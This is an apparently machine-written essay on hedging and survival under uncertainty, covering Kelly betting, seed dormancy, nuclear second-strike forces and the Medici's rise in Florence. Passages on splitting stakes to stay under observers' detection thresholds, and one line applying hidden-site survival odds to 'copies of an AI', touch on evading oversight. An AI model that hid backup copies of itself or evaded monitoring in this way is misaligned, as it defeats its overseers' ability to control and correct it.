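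For a race with many horses, the rule is to divide all the capital among them in proportion to each horse's chance of winning, given the tip. The odds don't affect this division as long as the track takes no cut. If the odds don't match the horses' true chances, the gambler's capital grows faster, but the tip still adds exactly the information it carries to the growth rate. When the track does take a cut, the formulas are more complicated, and sometimes it is best not to bet.

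The logarithm in the Kelly criterion, as investors now call this rule, comes from reinvestment. Kelly insists that it has nothing to do with how the gambler values money, though people often take the criterion for a rule about caution. In his example, a gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest the winnings. This man should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return every week, and in the long run he will certainly get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. Losing one bet does not reduce what he can stake on the next, so he has no reason to hedge.

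### What a forecast is worth to a plant

A gambler loses the money placed on a losing horse, but a seed that stays dormant in a good year only misses an opportunity and will probably still be alive next spring. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) showed that Kelly's result weakens to an upper limit when the wrong choice is not fatal. A cue can add no more to long-run growth than the information it carries about the environment, whatever the yields are.

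Bergstrom and Lachmann's proof for a perfect cue can be explained with seeds. Suppose one plant receives a perfect forecast, which is "good" half the time and "bad" the other half. A plant without the forecast can let half of its seeds behave as the informed plant's do after "good", and the other half as they do after "bad". In any year, at least half of its seeds then behave as the informed plant's do, so it grows at least half as fast. The forecast can therefore at most double a plant's yearly growth, a gain of one bit.

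The gap in the example, 0.93 bits, is slightly below this limit because dormant seeds survive good years as well as bad ones. If they died in good years, the best share of seeds to germinate would be exactly half. The hedging plant would then multiply by 5 in good years and by 0.45 in bad ones, which gives a growth factor of 1.5. The forecaster's growth factor of 3.0 is twice that, so the gap would be exactly one bit.

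A less accurate cue can still raise growth by as much as the information it carries. Suppose a cue in the soil predicts the year correctly 80 per cent of the time. The best response is for 78 per cent of the seeds to germinate after a favourable cue and 12 per cent after an unfavourable one. The growth factor then rises by 21 per cent, from 1.57 to 1.91, the same proportion as for Kelly's gambler. The gain matches the information here because some hedging is still worthwhile after either cue. A perfect forecast makes hedging pointless, and the extra information is then worth a little less. Going from 80 per cent accuracy to certainty supplies another 0.72 bits but adds only 0.65 doublings a year to growth.

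*Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds that the value of additional information declines much more steeply in a different model of self-replicating individuals. In that model, the first small amount of information is enormously valuable and each addition improves fitness less, although the gain never falls to zero. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that a cue adds nothing to growth if it doesn't change any seed's best course. With the desert yields used here, germination is worthwhile only if the chance of a good year is above 9 per cent, so a cue that raises the chance from 3 to 8 per cent has no value.

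These results set an upper bound on what foresight can add in a single round, but the advantage compounds. After five good years and five bad ones, the hedging population is 92 times its original size, while the forecaster's is 59,049 times. Someone who hedges instead of forecasting can be confident of surviving and still end up far behind a rival who knows what is coming.

### Evidence from the desert and the laboratory

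If hedging explains dormancy, species whose reproductive success varies more from year to year should keep more of their seed in the soil. Venable (2007), in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, tested this with 22 years of field data on ten species. Success was measured as the chance that a seedling survives to reproduce, multiplied by the number of seeds a survivor produces. The species whose success varied most had the lowest average share of seeds germinating, as the theory predicts. Their success also tended to depend most on rain during the growing season.

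Venable calls this a definitive test. It is certainly demanding, because few researchers have followed wild populations long enough to measure the relevant variation. But ten species is a small sample, and species that differ in risk may also differ in seed size or in what eats them, so the comparison supports the direction of the prediction better than it supports any exact share.

It is also hard to know whether the seeds are hedging. Dormancy may vary at random, or it may vary because seeds respond to signs of the coming season, which would make it partly a forecast. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues say field data often can't separate the two and that some organisms may do both. By the calculation above, a mixture of the two would grow faster than random hedging alone whenever the signs were informative enough to affect germination.

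In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) kept bacteria under controlled conditions that continually favoured new forms, so a strain that had just done well soon lost its advantage. At first, mutation produced one new form after another, and each took over in turn. Later, types evolved that switched at random between forms.

*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* notes that in such work it is difficult to tell random switching by identical genomes from a mixture of genetically different individuals. In this case the two forms were genetically identical, according to the Max Planck Society's *Bacteria expect the unexpected*. The hedging type differed from the original strain by nine mutations, the last of which caused the switching.

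The experiment is strong evidence that selection can produce hedging from a strain that lacked it. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in nature, because the researchers designed conditions in which any fixed form was bound to fail. Paul Rainey, one of the researchers, suggests that hedging may have been among the earliest evolutionary responses to changing environments. That is a reasonable guess, but an experiment on modern bacteria can't confirm it.

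### When hedgers lose races

Desert plants only have to persist, and Kelly's gambler benefits from a growing fortune even if someone else has a larger one. But in a race where only the leader wins anything, a hedger has to beat the luckiest of its rivals, and there may be many.

In the baseball example, suppose one bettor has the wire that is right 80 per cent of the time and follows Kelly's rule. A thousand others have no information about the games, and before each one they each toss a coin to pick a team and stake everything on it. Every bettor starts with one dollar.

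| Games played | Chance that at least one gambler has won every bet | That gambler's capital | Typical capital of the Kelly bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost 100% | $32 | $2.60 |
| 10 | 62% | $1,024 | $6.90 |
| 15 | 3% | $32,768 | $18 |
| 20 | 0.1% | $1,048,576 | $47 |

If the race ends after five games, the Kelly bettor almost certainly loses, despite being the only one with tips. Even if every tip were correct, the Kelly bettor's dollar would grow to only $10.50, while about 31 gamblers would have $32 each. After 20 games the Kelly bettor almost certainly wins, because everyone else is broke. The lead changes at around ten games, when the number of possible sequences of results overtakes the number of gamblers. Doubling the number of gamblers delays the change by only one game, and delaying it to the twentieth game would take about a million gamblers.

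In a short race against many rivals, even the best-informed bettor can have a better chance of winning by gambling than by hedging. If the race lasts eight games and a lottery settles ties, staking everything on each tip wins about 4 per cent of the time and Kelly's rule about 2 per cent. With nine games, staking everything wins about 6 per cent of the time and Kelly's rule about 14 per cent, so a single extra game can make hedging the better strategy.

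Kelly partly recognizes this, conceding that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He proves that in an endless game his gambler will "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. In a winner-takes-all race, coming second is worth no more than being broke, and the race may end before Kelly's gambler gets ahead.

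Some races end when a competitor reaches a certain size, however long that takes. If the first to multiply their money a hundredfold wins, a gambler needs seven straight wins, and about eight of the thousand will manage that. The Kelly bettor would typically need 24 games. If the target is a millionfold increase, a gambler needs 20 straight wins, and most of the time all thousand will be ruined before reaching it. Only the Kelly bettor is then left to win, although it will need about 72 games.

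Having many gamblers helps them only if they make different bets. In the desert, all plants without dormancy depend on the same rain, so the first bad year kills them all, whether there are ten or ten million. The hedger does worse if ruined gamblers can borrow another dollar or newcomers with large fortunes can join late, because ruin then no longer leaves the hedger without competitors.

A gambler who has $1,024 after ten games and bets it all again has an even chance of having nothing after the eleventh. The danger to the hedger comes from a gambler who stops in time or uses the lead to shut the others out. Kelly acknowledges that his proof doesn't cover people who change their stakes as they go. If the lucky gambler simply kept the $1,024, the informed bettor would typically need another 26 games to catch up, and might not get to play them if the leader could use the money to prevent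 it.

### Whether small stakes are harder to notice

Neither Kelly's model nor the seed models include an opponent who watches for hedgers and tries to stop them. The field and laboratory studies measured survival and reproduction, so they give no direct evidence on whether many small stakes attract less attention than one large one. Arithmetic can still show what the answer depends on.

In a betting pool, the money staked on a horse determines its odds. Kelly notes that if an outcome pays too well, people bet on it and the odds fall. Suppose $10,000 lies evenly on ten horses and the track takes nothing, so that each horse pays $10 for every dollar. A gambler who puts $1,000 on one horse cuts its payout to $5.50, and anyone can see the change on the board. If the gambler puts $100 on each horse instead, the odds stay the same, but the gambler gets back exactly $1,000 whichever horse wins.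 Kelly treats such cancelling bets as a way of holding money back. To make a profit, the gambler has to bet differently from the crowd, and doing so changes the odds.

Outside a betting pool, whether splitting a large stake helps to hide it depends on how observers look. If they examine only transactions above a certain size, as some tax and banking rules require, splitting the stake can hide it completely. If they inspect a random sample, every extra stake is another chance of discovery. Suppose one large stake has a 40 per cent chance of being noticed within a year. Splitting it into ten equal stakes lowers the chance that any is noticed only if each has less than about a 5 per cent chance, assuming the chances are independent. Each small stake is a tenth of the size of the large one, and must be less than about an eighth as likely to be noticed.

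Differences between bets matter more than their size when discovering one can reveal the others, as may happen with a country's hidden weapons. Many pathogens randomly switch the molecules on their surface, so an immune system that recognises one version may miss the next. A pathogen with only one version would not get this protection by spreading in small numbers to many parts of the body.

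## Nuclear retaliatory forces: redundancy and its limits

Unlike a drought, which doesn't get worse because a plant has kept seeds in the soil, enemy planners study the forces they would have to destroy and look for the best way to do it. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND worked on this problem for the US Air Force in the 1950s. The United States hoped to deter a Soviet nuclear attack by threatening a devastating reply, mainly from the bombers of its Strategic Air Command, but a surprise attack could destroy those bombers on the ground. Wohlstetter (1958) argues in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence therefore depends on a second-strike force, one that can still strike back after the enemy's first blow. Having more weapons than the enemy before the attack is not enough, because one old atomic bomb might destroy a great many modern jets.

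### An attack with no date

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) warned the Air Force not to rely on intelligence to reveal an attack in time. An attacker can call off preparations until the last moment, so the most definite answer beforehand to whether an attack will come is "Perhaps", and the time and place are even less certain. Soviet commanders could also hide the signs of a real attack among routine exercises.

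The team therefore analysed many possible attacks, much as RAND's water analysts later did with droughts. The raids ranged from 56 to many hundreds of bombers, with different routes, altitudes and targets. In one of the simplest, 500 Soviet bombers flew straight across the northern radar line, which gave over four hours' warning on average. About 120 still got through, and only 12 per cent of the Strategic Air Command's aircraft took off ready for combat.

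Some official war games had produced more comforting results because their designers fixed the amount of warning beforehand and sent the enemy against the strongest defences. Wohlstetter calls these convenient attacks "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". But RAND calculated that by 1960 Soviet bombers would be able to fly around the end of the radar line and reach Omaha by way of Mexico.

The analysts still had to predict the capabilities of Soviet weapons, including their range, explosive power and accuracy. Such forecasts were poor even for American weapons. Wohlstetter mentions a missile whose estimated cost rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957.

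### What dispersal can and cannot do

One way to protect bombers from a surprise attack is to spread them over more bases. The enemy then has to send a larger raid, which is easier to detect. The Air Force planned to expand from 29 bases in the United States to 55.

However, an enemy can often add weapons more cheaply than the defender can add bases. Wohlstetter estimates that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, costs perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it costs perhaps $16 million. After allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he estimates that the defender loses at least ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, which implies about three missiles per squadron.

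The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter even an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were in extremely strong shelters at ten separate places, the chance of any surviving would be about one in a million. The attacker could fire 1,000 missiles at each bomber, so these odds require each missile to have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of destroying its target.

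Putting the bases in different countries did not help much either. A missile's flight time is easy to calculate, so an enemy could time the launches to hit Britain, Okinawa and California almost simultaneously.

RAND concluded that no single remedy would work, and recommended about fifty measures, including better radar cover, faster take-offs, shelters and spare airfields. The measures had to work together because many of them depended on warning of an attack. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) had already found that the defences planned for the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning, since even bomber crews on alert would not know to take off.

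### Bombers, land missiles and submarines

Wohlstetter lists six hurdles for a retaliatory weapon. Its owner must be able to afford it and operate it safely in peacetime. It must then survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemty territory, get past the defences and destroy its target. A weapon has to clear every hurdle, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. If the chance is 80 per cent at each of the last five, only a third of the weapons succeed. If it is 95 per cent at four of them and 10 per cent at the fifth, only 8 per cent succeed.

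None of the weapons that Wohlstetter examined was best at every hurdle:

| Force | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers on alert at their bases | Can take off on uncertain warning, because commanders can recall them | Missiles, especially those launched from nearby submarines |
| Minuteman missiles in shelters | Can survive an attack that comes with little warning | Few decoys to get past defences; poor against sheltered targets |
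| Polaris missiles on submarines | Hard to find and attack | Orders may not get through; few decoys; poor against sheltered targets |

The United States came to rely on all three kinds of force, known as the triad. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs*, the main justification during the Cold War, apart from rivalry between the armed services, was that if one part failed the others could still do the job. An enemy who could destroy bombers on the ground would still need a different method to find the submarines. If the enemy had an independent, even chance of disabling each part, the chance of disabling all three would be one in eight.

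The table also shows where the forces' independence was doubtful. The designers of Minuteman and Polaris had kept both missiles small to make them easier to disperse or move, so better Soviet defences would have weakened both at once.

### One fault, many failures

Suppose a force has ten units, and each has a 30 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Now add a 5 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, like the earthquake that closed all three supply routes. The chance of losing all ten becomes

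0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 5 per cent,

which is more than 8,000 times higher. Making the units twice as likely to fail, at 60 per cent each, would raise the total risk only to about 5.6 per cent. But halving the chance of the common cause would halve the total risk, so the owner should spend the next dollar on finding shared weaknesses.

In October 2010, F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 of its Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of all American land-based nuclear missiles, for about 45 minutes (Pessin, 2010, *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*). The base's silos are hardened against attack and spread over 9,600 square miles (F.E. Warren Air Force Base, *90 MW Fact Sheet*), but cables connect the missiles to shared control centres. An Air Force spokesman told the American Forces Press Service that one centre apparently "didn't wait to take its turn" to communicate.

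Investigators traced the fault to a replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch out of position, according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*. The card had jammed communications between the missiles and all five of their control centres. If each missile had independently been out of contact 1 per cent of the time, the chance of all 50 being out of contact at a given moment would have been one in 10¹⁰⁰. The distance between the silos protected them from a single bomb but not from a fault in equipment they shared.

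The same fault had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations that followed. The investigators thought that laying a straightedge across the cards after replacing one might have prevented the 2010 failure. Redundancy can make such neglect easier, because a fault seems less urgent when the rest of the system can absorb it.

During the outage, the Air Force lost contact with 50 missiles but said it could still have launched them, according to *Pentagon: Equipment outage at Wyoming nuke site* in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the outage had no effect on the arsenal as a whole, because the bombers and submarines remained available. The protection came from having different kinds of weapon, since the fault affected all 50 copies of the same missile.

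### Many hiding places

A defender can also hide weapons. If a hidden site has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month, the chance that a searcher finds it within a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5 per cent. With ten such sites, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91 per cent. The owner of ten sites should therefore expect the searcher to learn that hidden sites exist.

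Whether this matters depends on what the searcher learns from the first discovery. If it gives no clue to the other sites, the chance that all ten are found within the year is only about 2 in ten million. If it always exposes the rest, the chance is 91 per cent, and the owner would be much safer with a single site. Even if only one discovery in ten exposes the rest, the chance that all ten are found is about 20 per cent, almost the same as for one site, so the extra nine add hardly any protection against losing everything. The same calculation applies to any hidden backups, including copies of an AI.

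Finding one site is likely to lead a searcher to others if the sites share a supplier, a list of locations or a communications link that the searcher can follow, or if the searcher has found a method, such as a way to recognise the sound of one class of submarine. It is less likely to do so if the searcher found the site by luck and nobody there knows where the others are. Movement also protects submarines, because their positions soon go out of date, whereas a silo stays where it is.

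### Whether better sensors are eroding survival

RAND recommended shelters in 1956 because missiles were inaccurate. It expected half of the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to land at least 5 nautical miles from their targets, or perhaps 2 at best. If *r* is the distance within which an explosion destroys the target, and *c* is the distance within which half the missiles land, a common approximation for the chance of destroying it with one missile is

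1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²).

RAND put *r* at a little over 4 nautical miles for a one-megaton bomb and unprotected bombers. Suppose that a shelter reduces it to half a mile:

| Half of missiles land within | Unprotected bomber destroyed | Sheltered bomber destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nautical miles | 36% | 0.7% |
| 2 nautical miles | 94% | 4% |
| 0.5 nautical miles | almost 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 nautical miles | almost 100% | almost 100% |

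A shelter gives excellent protection at the missile accuracy RAND thought most likely, but it is almost worthless against a missile that lands within a tenth of a mile. The strategy did not need a forecast of the attack, but it did depend on missiles remaining too inaccurate to land that close.

Countries have protected their nuclear arsenals by hardening and hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that gains in accuracy have undercut hardening, and that advances in remote sensing are now undercutting concealment. They conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and avoid reducing its own.

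The calculation above supports Lieber and Press on fixed targets, but their claim about concealment is more doubtful. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. This gap is serious because a strike that leaves the submarines intact does not disarm the country. Other countries' forces may still be vulnerable, particularly if they have few submarines or none. In letters published in 2018, Carr and MacDonald of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted that many technologies were improving but asked for much stronger evidence of a dramatic new era. Lieber and Press replied that better guidance and sensing were making nuclear forces more vulnerable.

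Better sensors may not make a fleet much less safe until they are very good. To destroy ten submarines in one strike, an attacker has to know where all of them are at the same moment. If the attacker knows each submarine's position half the time, and the chances are independent, it knows all ten at once only about 0.1 per cent of the time. If it knows each position 90 per cent of the time, that rises to about 35 per cent. A long period of safety is therefore weak evidence that the next improvement in sensors will be harmless. A new detection method might also work on the whole fleet at once, which would make it a common cause of failure.

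The dispute has since widened beyond nuclear weapons and sensors. In their introduction to a collection of articles on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write that countries might use non-nuclear weapons to paralyse or limit an enemy's retaliation, which could tempt them to strike first in a crisis. They do not estimate how many weapons would survive. Kroenig expects new technology to reinforce stability if the United States and its allies adopt it. Both views could be right, because the same sensors can make one country's arsenal safer and another's more vulnerable.

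Strategists also disagree about how many weapons have to survive. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* explains that optimists think even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. RAND's analysts did not want to depend on this. They pointed out that in 1941 Japanese planners debated whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60–40 or 40–60, mostly thought them unfavourable, and attacked anyway. The attack shows that leaders sometimes accept bad odds, but Japan was not risking nuclear retaliation against its cities.

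### The price of being ready

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimates that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. This is 25 per cent more than its estimate two years earlier. The planned spending includes $228 billion for missile submarines, $140 billion for land-based missiles and $65 billion for bombers. Another $154 billion is for command, communications and early warning, which is more than for the land-based missiles. The total excludes the latest increase in the cost of Sentinel, the new land-based missile. Landay, reporting for Reuters, puts that increase at 81 per cent.

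Protection alone can be much cheaper. RAND estimated in 1956 that its measures would add about 5 per cent to planned spending on the Strategic Air Command and its defence. But it warned that keeping crews on alert could take time away from training and so make the force less ready in future.

A country that intends only to strike back loses speed mainly because it must wait for its enemy to choose when to strike first. Wohlstetter warns planners not to assume that the enemy is as uncertain as they are, since an attacker can watch the defences for years and pick a favourable moment.

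### Visible enough to deter

A retaliatory force can deter only an enemy who knows about it. RAND noted that a secret source of warning has no deterrent value, however reliable, and quoted Admiral Radford's remark that deterrence "must be visible". A country therefore announces that it has missile submarines but conceals where they are. It can disclose where its silos are if their protection does not depend on secrecy. An actor that keeps its entire force secret gets no deterrence from it until it reveals something.

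Wohlstetter also warns that missiles placed near an enemy can be mistaken for preparations for a surprise attack if they are able to strike first but unlikely to survive an attack. They might then provoke the war they are supposed to prevent.

RAND thought that both superpowers could protect their forces, and that a country's ability to do so was the most important source of stability. When both succeed, neither can disarm the other. Wohlstetter observes that the threat of massive retaliation is hard to believe in a minor dispute, because carrying it out would bring enormous losses in return. It might become believable if one side had a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Without one, a country seeking dominance would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons before they could be used. It would need to know where they were at the moment of attack, whereas the defender can survive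 without knowing when the attack will come.

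## The Medici in Florence: gathering flexible resources among rivals

In fifteenth-century Florence, the Medici went from surviving among rival families to ruling them. The city was a republic run by its leading families, who in 1400 barred the Medici from public office for twenty years because some Medici had joined a plot against the government. By the end of 1434 the banker Cosimo de' Medici controlled the city, though he never held high office for more than a few months at a time. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) argue that for most of those years he had no plan to take power. He did have flexible resources: ready money, relatives by marriage, and people who owed him favours.

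### Who was tied to whom

Padgett and Ansell identified 215 elite families. A family qualified if several of its members spoke regularly in the government's advisory meetings or were eligible for the leading offices, or if it was one of the old noble clans. Dale Kent's history *The Rise of the Medici* (1978) recorded at least one marriage or business tie for 92 of the 215. Padgett and Ansell coded nine kinds of tie from the book, including marriages, trade, partnerships, bank jobs, loans and friendships.

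The Medici party and its opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, had similar wealth. In the tax records, the median family had about 20,900 florins on the Medici side and about 21,100 on the other. The Medici party also contained plenty of old families. People at the time nevertheless thought the Medici led the "new men", whose families had only recently gained the right to hold office, against the old and rich.

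Marriage and business ties predicted people's loyalties much better. Padgett and Ansell grouped families that had similar ties to outsiders. They found that 28 of the 92 families had regular access to the rest of the elite only through the Medici.

| | Backed the Medici | Split | Backed the oligarchs | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Medici and the 28 families around them | 26 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
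| The other 63 families | 4 | 10 | 31 | 18 |

The match is a little less impressive than it looks. Some of the marriages date from the early 1430s, when the parties already existed, so loyalty may have led to those marriages. Kent also identified the oligarchs from lists of people the Medici exiled after winning, so the Medici had decided who counted as an enemy.

The Medici kept two kinds of follower apart. They married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with new men in their own quarter, San Giovanni. Only 14 per cent of their marriages were within the quarter, compared with 36 per cent for four of the grandest oligarch families. But 59 per cent of their business ties were within it, compared with 31 per cent for the same four families. The old families looked down on the new men and seldom met them, so the two halves of the party had little to do with each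 other except through the Medici.

This made rebellion difficult. Ten followers form 45 pairs who might combine against their leader, but followers with no ties to one another have to approach a stranger or go through the leader. The oligarchs, by contrast, had intermarried so much that every family had several others to consult, and many had enough status to claim the leadership.

### How the position arose

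The Medici formed this network out of necessity, not by design. In 1378 the city's wool workers revolted and briefly took over the government, and some old families, including the Medici, sided with them. When the oligarchs returned to power in 1382, they shunned these families in marriage and tied the remaining families of San Giovanni to themselves. In Padgett and Ansell's data, the Medici made no marriage in their own quarter between about 1395 and 1420. They had to look for partners elsewhere, often among other outcasts.

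The new men joined the Medici later. Wars against Milan and Lucca between 1424 and 1433 brought taxes heavy enough to ruin families, and because neighbours assessed one another's taxes, everyone needed influential friends nearby. The oligarchs abolished the religious brotherhoods through which new men had organised, and their marriages to one another discouraged any of them from helping the new men. The Medici had only recently begun to marry back into oligarch families, so they were still free to help, and they helped some of the new men in San Giovanni. More than 90 per cent of the new families tied to the Medici by business, loans or patronage became active supporters.

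Padgett and Ansell date the first evidence of organised Medici interference in elections to 1427. They conclude that Cosimo discovered the political use of his network only after others had shaped it. The argument is strong for the early years, since Cosimo was born in 1389 and could hardly have planned marriages that took place when he was a child. It is weaker for the later years, because he was famous for hiding his aims, and the record would look much the same whether he hid them or had none.

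### Robust action

Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo de' Medici's style robust action. His moves served several purposes at once and committed him to none of them, so rivals could not infer a single aim. Like a robust plan for a river, robust action works in many futures, but it also has to work while other people are trying to narrow the actor's choices.

In 1427 and 1428, for example, Cosimo put a large share of his bank's assets into the city's short-term debt. He earned above-average interest as a banker and helped pay for the war as a citizen. He also received a seat for a year on the board that managed such loans. It was hard to accuse him of buying power, because a banker had an ordinary reason to lend at a good rate to a city that needed money.

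Cosimo was just as noncommittal in conversation. He rarely spoke in public, and he sent petitioners away with a polite promise to look into the matter. When Neri Capponi, a leading politician, asked him to speak more clearly, he told Capponi to learn his language.

The Florentines were quick to suspect self-interest, but the Medici's vagueness worked on them because the family really did have incompatible supporters. New men could believe that the family was on their side, while old families could believe that it was using the new men to recover its former place. The old families were closer to the truth. After Cosimo took over in 1434, the number of new families admitted to office rose to only about a quarter of the peak that usually followed a change of regime.

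Padgett and Ansell compare this with chess, where experts often choose moves that keep several lines of attack open and try to force the opponent to commit first. During the wars, Medici supporters held enough offices to block the oligarchs' tax proposals. Blocking them was enough because the oligarchs were losing their fortunes and had to act. They chose repression, which made them look selfish and made their next steps easy to guess. A planner who can push rivals into a predictable course needs to forecast fewer responses.

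### What Cosimo did and did not have to foresee

Cosimo did not have to know that Florence would go to war, how long the wars would last or which families would go bankrupt. But he did rely on old families continuing to refuse to marry new men, new men continuing to need a patron, and bankers elsewhere in Italy accepting his money. If the oligarchs had offered the new men a fair share of offices, or had let the outcasts marry back into their circle, the Medici would have had much less to offer either group.

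The oligarchs noticed one of the gaps they had left. They had concentrated on San Giovanni and neglected Santo Spirito, a less fashionable quarter across the river. All four Medici marriages that Padgett and Ansell date to the early 1430s were with Santo Spirito families. By then the oligarchs were also arranging marriages there, but mostly with families who were already well connected.

### Exile and return

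Although the Medici kept their aims secret, everyone in Florence could see that they were rich and had many friends. According to Machiavelli, the statesman Niccolò da Uzzano had warned years earlier that Cosimo's father was becoming dangerously popular. His colleagues ignored him. When the war with Lucca ended in 1433, the oligarchs finally exiled Cosimo, his brother Lorenzo and several allies.

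This was the one event that Cosimo predicted. He had already moved much of his wealth out of the city, where his enemies could not confiscate it, and he used it to win support in Venice. Several oligarchs were about as rich as he was, and the Strozzi family had about 50% more wealth than the Medici, but these rivals often held their wealth in forms that were harder to move. Cosimo had more cash because of the pope's banking business.

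The network gave Cosimo a way back. Florence filled its chief offices every two months by drawing names from bags, and the oligarchs had not managed to remove all the Medici supporters' names. In 1434 a draw selected enough of those supporters to worry the oligarchs. That was luck, but Cosimo did not need any particular draw to go his way, because his money and friends let him last through several. If each draw independently had a 20 per cent chance of favouring him, the chance of at least one success in a year of six draws would be 74 per cent.

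Rinaldo degli Albizzi, the oligarchs' leader, then ordered his supporters to bring their troops to a square and seize the city hall. Only some came, and when they saw who was missing, they began to leave, while Rinaldo pleaded with Palla Strozzi to send more men. The Medici side quickly gathered a force to defend the government, even though Cosimo and Lorenzo were still in Venice, and the oligarchs gave up without a battle. The government recalled Cosimo and exiled his enemies. Padgett and Ansell's article dates the confrontation to September 1433, but it must have happened in 1434, because *Leonardo Bruni, the Medici, and the Florentine Histories* (Ianziti, 2008) dates the return of Cosimo and his followers to that year.

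When one family holds a party together, removing that family could disable the whole party. The oligarchs exiled the brothers but failed to stop them from sending secret instructions home. If the oligarchs had cut off those communications or killed both men, the family's followers, who had so few ties to one another, might have found it as hard to act together as the oligarchs did.

The Medici victory came 52 years after the oligarchs returned to power, although the family seems to have worked deliberately as a party for only the last seven or eight of those years. Rivals noticed the family's growing power well before the victory and had a real opportunity to stop it.

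### The trouble with studying a winner

Some family was likely to dominate Florence, and historians would have looked for why it succeeded. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from those who succeeded without counting those who did the same things and failed. Suppose ten families keep their options open, ten commit themselves early, and chance alone decides which of the twenty wins. Half the time a flexible family will win, and a study of that family will make flexibility look like the cause.

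Padgett and Ansell compare the Medici with the Alberti, a very rich family who were the pope's main bankers before them. The oligarchs drove the Alberti into exile in the 1390s and the family did not come back to rule, so banking wealth was not enough. Padgett and Ansell think the Medici fared better because they kept ties to both the oligarchs and their opponents. They trace this back to 1393, when Vieri de' Medici calmed a crowd that wanted him to lead a revolt, and so earned some grudging tolerance from the oligarchs. But their source for the episode is Machiavelli, who wrote more than a century later, and two families are too few to separate strategy from luck.

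The failed seizure of the city hall is better evidence, because both parties faced the same crisis on the same day and only one managed to act together. It supports the claim that a centralised network can mobilise quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that families who tried to copy Cosimo's ambiguity would usually benefit.

### Control without prediction in business

To learn how often a strategy works, you need a sample that includes failures. In *Prediction and control under uncertainty*, Wiltbank, Read and colleagues (2009) collected one from angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into very young companies. They wanted to test team member Saras Sarasvathy's idea that, to the extent people can control the future, they do not need to predict it.

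Sarasvathy had studied founders of large, lasting firms who had more than 15 years' experience. They started from what they knew, whom they knew and what they could afford to lose, rather than choosing a goal and then looking for the means. They made use of surprises and let early partners help shape the product. Such a founder prefers a smaller customer who will pay half the cost of equipment now to one who might someday place huge orders. This choice requires no market forecast, but the founder must judge correctly that the customer will pay. Like a study of the Medici, Sarasvathy's study has the weakness of selecting people who had already succeeded.

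For the 2009 sample, the researchers approached about 600 people through angel groups and an online network, and 121 gave complete answers. Together, these investors had made 1,038 investments and closed 414. They had lost money on 64 per cent of the closed investments, while 20 per cent were "home runs", with returns above 100 per cent a year.

In the survey, these investors imagined that they had invented a headset for controlling a computer with eye movements, and rated possible next steps from 1 to 7. One question concerned predictions of where the market was heading. An investor could agree with using them to make forecasts, with ignoring them because they left out the effect of the invention, or with both. Each person therefore received separate scores for prediction and control.

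| Investors who scored higher on | Size of investments | Losing exits | Home runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Larger | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Control | No clear difference | Fewer | No clear difference |

Investors with above-average prediction scores invested about twice as much in each company as the others, without any detectable benefit. Wiltbank and colleagues conclude that an emphasis on control reduces failures without reducing successes.

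There are several reasons to doubt it. The analysis of outcomes covers only 70 investors. It counts each investor's losing exits and adjusts for how many investments they had made, but not for how many had closed. More than 600 of the 1,038 investments were still open, so an investor whose weak companies were still operating would appear to have had fewer failures.

The size of the effects makes it a serious possibility that control-minded investors simply closed fewer investments of every kind. If the published coefficients are in the survey's original units, as their size suggests, an investor with a control score one standard deviation above average had about 0.7 fewer losing exits than the average of 2.4, a reduction of 28 per cent, and about 0.2 fewer home runs than the average of 0.8, a reduction of 21 per cent. The second reduction is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but two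 reductions of similar size are roughly what one would expect if these investors had closed fewer investments overall.

A few home runs also produce most of the returns. In later slides on angel investing, Wiltbank reports that 10 per cent of exits produced 90 per cent of the cash returned. An investor who avoided a quarter of the losses but missed one of the few big successes could easily end up poorer, and a count of exits would not show this.

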